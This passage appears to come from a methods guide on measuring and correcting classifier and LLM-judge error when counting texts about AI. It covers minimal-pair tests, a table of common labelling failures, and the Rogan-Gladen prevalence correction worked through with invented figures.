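In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) withdrew a published finding because the model that scored the results may have counted agents as making a false statement when they were only reporting one. In the experiments, teams of three AI agents planned a trip, and one agent's instructions named the wrong city. In a later, unpublished round, sharing every agent's messages with the others seemed to raise the rate of false statements from 28.9% to 55.4%, and the error appeared to be spreading.

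However, the scoring model was told to flag anything incompatible with the facts, so it would flag an agent that wrote "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", even though that agent was correcting the mistake. Rodrigues had three other models relabel the saved messages, separating what an agent asserted from what it attributed to somebody else. The rate of asserted errors fell by 2.1 percentage points when the agents shared messages, a change too small to distinguish from zero. None of the 50 messages from teammates who could see the wrong city was labelled as asserting it by a majority of the three models.

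The three models agreed with each other on about 95% of the labels for assertions (kappa 0.75 to 0.79). They could still have made the same mistakes, and people have not yet checked their labels. In later trials with Claude models as judges, the result depended on whether both judges had to agree.

An analyst comparing AI texts from two years could make the same mistake. If people published 10,000 more essays about deceptive AI in the second year, a classifier that mislabels one in five essays as a depiction would count 2,000 extra depictions. The analyst might conclude that stories about deceptive AI were becoming more common when only the number of essays had grown.

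### Failures to look for

A team can find many errors with paired passages that differ in only one respect. Yadav and Bhardwaj wrote 163 such pairs. In one, the first sentence reports that somebody called a woman a slur, and the second says that calling a woman that slur is wrong. They counted a pair as correct only if a classifier labelled both sentences correctly. On the pairs that shared a slur, their best simple classifier got 93% of the sentences right but only 82% of the pairs. A leading language model got everything right, but it had helped to write the test, so its score is an upper limit on what to expect.

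Wang and Song could predict the share of correct pairs from the models' accuracy on single passages, so counting pairs added almost nothing. Paired passages are still useful because they show what changed the label. One of their models was about 96% accurate overall, yet its answer changed in 10.5% of the hateful templates when they swapped only the group the sentence attacked. A team working on AI texts could swap "HAL 9000", "Claude" and "the scheduling assistant" in the same sentence to see whether the label changes.

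The examples in this table are invented:

| Failure | Sign | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Mention taken for use | Denials count as claims. | Compare "Chatbots lie to their users" with "It is a myth that chatbots lie to their users". The frame should change. |
| Labels follow keywords | Nearly every passage containing "deceived" gets the same frame. | Compare "The assistant deceived the driver" with "Suppose the assistant deceived the driver". The frame should change. |
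| Genre taken for frame | Every textbook passage is "argument" and every news passage is "reported as fact". | Put the same account of a lying AI under a headline and under a chapter title. It should be a depiction both times. |
| Warnings coded as hostility to AI | Every warning gets a negative attitude label. | Compare "I love this assistant, but never let it approve its own brake checks" with "I hate this assistant, so never let it approve its own brake checks". Both are warnings, but the attitudes differ. |
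| Safety sites coded by address | Every text from a safety forum gets the same frame. | Hide the address, or swap the addresses of a story and an essay. The frames should stay the same. |

Two of the four filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested were keyword lists. The decisions of three separate safety models partly agreed with those of one list, which contained sexual vocabulary (kappa 0.25 to 0.50). The study's annotators would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged.

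Genre and address can make a classifier look much better than it is. The misogynistic Hinglish comments used different vocabulary from the harmless ones, which were mostly about work and everyday matters, so a classifier could score well by recognising the topic. Somebody had also replaced the offensive words with codes, and a rule that labelled every comment containing a code as misogynistic was always right.

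A classifier can also learn to guess the label from the web address. If 95% of the sampled texts from a safety forum are arguments, a classifier that uses only the address will label every text there an argument, so it will be 95% accurate on that forum but miss every story. The address is still a useful clue to satire, but it should not override a frame that is clear from the wording.

### Correcting the count

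Some errors will remain after the team has improved the rules and the prompt, but the team can correct the totals if it knows how common those errors are. To find out, it uses the hand-labelled sample to measure the classifier's sensitivity (the share of depictions it labels as depictions) and specificity (the share of framed texts it labels as framed).

Take the 40,000 depictions of misaligned AI and 60,000 framed texts from the invented corpus, and suppose that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%:

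| | Labelled as depictions | Labelled as framed |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 depictions | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| 60,000 framed texts | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| Total | 48,000 | 52,000 |

The classifier reports 48,000 depictions, which is 8,000 too many. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to correct such a figure with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The observed share is made up of depictions that the classifier found and framed texts that it mislabelled:

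observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.48 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 40%, which is correct.

The formula corrects the total but not the individual labels, so a developer who removes everything labelled as a depiction will still lose 12,000 essays and keep 4,000 stories.

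Oversampling hard cases can also distort the correction. Suppose 48,000 of the framed texts are easy and the classifier gets 90% of them right, while the other 12,000 are hard and it gets 40% right. Its specificity for the whole corpus is 80%. But a sample with 100 texts of each kind would put it at 65%, and the formula would then return 24% instead of 40%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of being picked. Each easy text would then count as 480 texts and each hard one as 120, which brings the specificity back to 80%.

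A small sample makes the corrected figure uncertain. If the team estimates a specificity of 80% from 100 randomly chosen framed texts, the true value could easily be between 72% and 88%. The corrected share would then range from 32% to 46%, even if the sensitivity were exactly right. With 400 framed texts, the range would be 36% to 43%. The team should publish the range along with the corrected figure.

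*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, and the paper used these figures to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. To estimate the uncertainty, the calculation was repeated 10,000 times with resampled data. The paper notes that the correction assumes the same error rates throughout the larger set. A classifier for texts about AI may be more accurate on news than on forum posts, so a team should estimate its error rates separately for each kind of source.

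The formula becomes unstable if the classifier is poor. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is only 0.1, so a change of 1 percentage point in the observed share changes the corrected share by 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem.

When a label is very rare, even a good classifier's false positives can outnumber the real cases. If 1,000 passages in a million are parodies in an AI's own voice, a classifier with a specificity of 99% will wrongly label 9,990 other passages as parodies. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police reports of car crashes, had a similarly rare subject and applied the correction only to reports selected at an earlier stage, about 78% of which were real cases. A team could likewise search broadly for likely parodies and then correct the count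 within the results. It would also have to check a sample of the remaining passages for parodies that the search missed.
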